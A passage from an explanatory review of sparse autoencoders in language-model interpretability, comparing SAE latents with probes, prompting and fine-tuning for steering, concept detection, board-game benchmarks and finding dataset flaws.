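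In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda compared a latent with an existing steering vector for anger in GPT-2 XL. The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations on "Anger" and "Calm". Among the latents active on "Anger", they found a single latent for anger. Adding its direction produced more angry text than the steering vector did for the same increase in the model's prediction loss, even though most latents in the SAE were dead.

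Their second example, weddings, went less well. Most of the latents in the wedding vector were readable, but a vector built from hand-picked ones steered much worse than the original. Some latents from the sentence that the method subtracts also mattered, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The SAE was more useful for editing the original vector, which contained two latents for spaces, left over from padding the text. Removing those latents' directions improved the vector. A newer SAE with fewer dead latents might do better, but two concepts in one model are too few to say much about steering in general.

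### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. For steering, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows averages across the four layers.

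| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
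| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Bad labels explain much of the SAE's poor detection score. When Wu and colleagues used training examples to find the best latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as a classifier that only counts words. But the latents chosen this way did not steer any better. The contrast was sharper for linear probes, which were among the best methods for detection but steered worse than SAEs.

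### Choosing latents by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench steered with the wrong latents. One latent they examined is active on the word "primary", but amplifying it eventually made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent promotes words like "hair" and can steer a story towards hair while keeping it coherent. Latents like the first are common in early layers, and latents like the second are common in late ones.

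To tell them apart, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours most when multiplied directly by the model's output matrix. They then amplify the latent while the model reads "In my experience," and compute

output score = P(amplified) − P(original)

P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank and V is the vocabulary size. For any likely token, r/V is close to zero, so the score is roughly the rise in that token's probability. It needs no labelled examples and takes about one run of the model per latent.

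In their first test, latents with high output scores produced more of the listed tokens in longer texts. That is partly built in, because the score and the test use the same list. AxBench is a more independent check, and they reran its SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
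| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, but that compares their filtered results with AxBench's published ones. Compared with their own rerun of the unfiltered latents, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge raised the unfiltered scores in the rerun. Either could also affect the comparison with ReFT-r1 and LoRA, which they did not rerun. Filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the average, so the filtered averages cover fewer concepts, and probably easier ones, than the baselines' averages do. Steering towards a concept whose latent fails the filter still requires another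 method.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that better labels may matter more than the output score. They matched latents in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. Steering scores for several forums were close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, though prompting still scored higher. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. The comparison with LoRA favours the SAE, because the procedure keeps only concepts that have a well-matched latent. The tags also seem easier than the original labels, since prompting scored higher on them, and they did not retest LoRA.

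The choice of SAE seems to matter less than the choice of latent. Jørgensen and Hansen saw little difference between SAEs with high and low L0. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on three models, and found that selecting latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token gave better steering than using the output score or no selection. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that taking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best choice, and suggests adding split latents that point in a similar direction. Selection also mattered in Delisle and Tan's steering test, where latents from the usual importance ranking never worked on three models.

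Even successful steering is weak evidence that a latent's direction is accurate, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random decoders could match trained ones on RAVEL's editing test. Prompting is hard to beat for everyday control of a chat model because developers train these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking whether a latent's label is right.

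### Board games, where the answer is known

When an SAE lacks a good latent for harmful intent, it may have missed the concept, or the language model may not represent the concept as a single feature. Board games make it easier to tell which explanation is right. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves. Linear probes on its residual stream can classify each of the 64 squares as empty, holding the current player's disc or holding the opponent's.

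In early 2024 a researcher trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 6 of a board-game model. Linear probes could detect 180 features, each for a particular square being in a particular state, with an AUROC above 0.9. The SAE had equally accurate latents for only 9 of these features, all of which tracked whether a square was empty. SAEs trained with ten different seeds found features in roughly the same parts of the board.

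An independent team then reported very similar results with several dictionary widths and L1 penalties. They used the original OthelloGPT, which makes illegal moves about 0.01% of the time, compared with 5% for the first researcher's copy. The low count therefore did not come from a badly trained language model or one person's code. But untying the first SAE's encoder and decoder weights and trying earlier layers did raise the count from 9 to 33. A reader also thought the SAE was badly undertrained and needed 10 to 100 times as much data.

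*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a benchmark, with over 500 SAEs for Othello and as many for chess. Coverage is the average F1 score of the latents that best detect each piece on each square. Board reconstruction instead combines all latents that detect some piece on some square with at least 95% precision. The table gives the best scores.

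| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The large gap between the two scores helps to explain the earlier result. Suppose four latents each detect a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, with no false alarms. Each has an F1 of only 0.4, but together they detect every case. The SAEs captured most of the board, but in narrower pieces than "a knight on f3". Those pieces may describe the model reasonably well, since it need not divide the board as people do, but they make a chosen concept harder to find. The random-weights row also shows that these scores, unlike some automated interpretability scores, depend on what the language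 model learned.

The training recipe affected the scores too. Doubling the width to 8,192 latents improved both measures, even though the usual measures of sparsity and loss barely changed. Karvonen and colleagues also introduced p-annealing, which replaces an L1 penalty with

λ × sum of fᵢᵖ

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 1, activations of 0.1 and 10 incur penalties of 0.1λ and 10λ. At p = 0.2 the penalties are 0.63λ and 1.58λ, so the penalty comes closer to counting active latents. ReLU SAEs trained this way had about the same coverage as gated SAEs.

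The benchmark covered only ReLU and gated SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs would be worth testing, since they reduce absorption. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favours SAEs over linear probes for studying OthelloGPT, but for separating the parts of compound features rather than classifying squares.

### Looking for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that most negative results come from tasks where someone has already named the concept. Researchers can then train a linear probe on labelled examples or ask for the concept directly in a prompt. An SAE probe starts at a disadvantage on these tasks because the SAE discards some of the information in the activations. But an SAE lists concepts that might explain a pattern, which neither a probe nor a prompt can do.

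Peng, Movva and colleagues give two main examples of using latents to find concepts. Movva and colleagues search for concepts that predict which headlines attract readers or which party a congressional speaker belongs to. Lindsey and colleagues trace the concepts a language model represents while it does addition or writes a poem. Neither example is direct evidence for residual stream SAEs, since the first uses embeddings of whole texts and the second uses transcoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues also outline uses in fairness, auditing and health research, but these are mostly proposals.

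Finding flaws in datasets is a more direct test, and SAEs helped with it. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before training their probes, so the SAE improved the linear probe, which then outperformed the SAE. They were not sure they would have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes.

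Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find flaws in two datasets, then found the same flaws without an SAE. In one dataset, a punctuation latent revealed that ChatGPT's texts were more likely than human ones to end in a full stop. They found the same flaw by running an ordinary linear probe over other text and reading the passages where it scored highest. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, both methods flagged sentences that appeared to be mislabelled. On the mislabelled sentences, however, a single latent agreed with the corrected labels more often than the probe did, probably because the probe had learned from the wrong labels.

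The division between known and unknown concepts is therefore useful but not strict. In one experiment that Kantamneni and colleagues cite, SAEs beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce, even though the concept was known in advance. Smith and colleagues regard most such successes as niche. For discovery, an SAE's main practical advantage is that its latents already have labels and can show separate causes that a probe would mix into one direction. To measure that advantage, researchers could plant several flaws in a dataset or model and compare how many of them teams find in a fixed time with and without an SAE.
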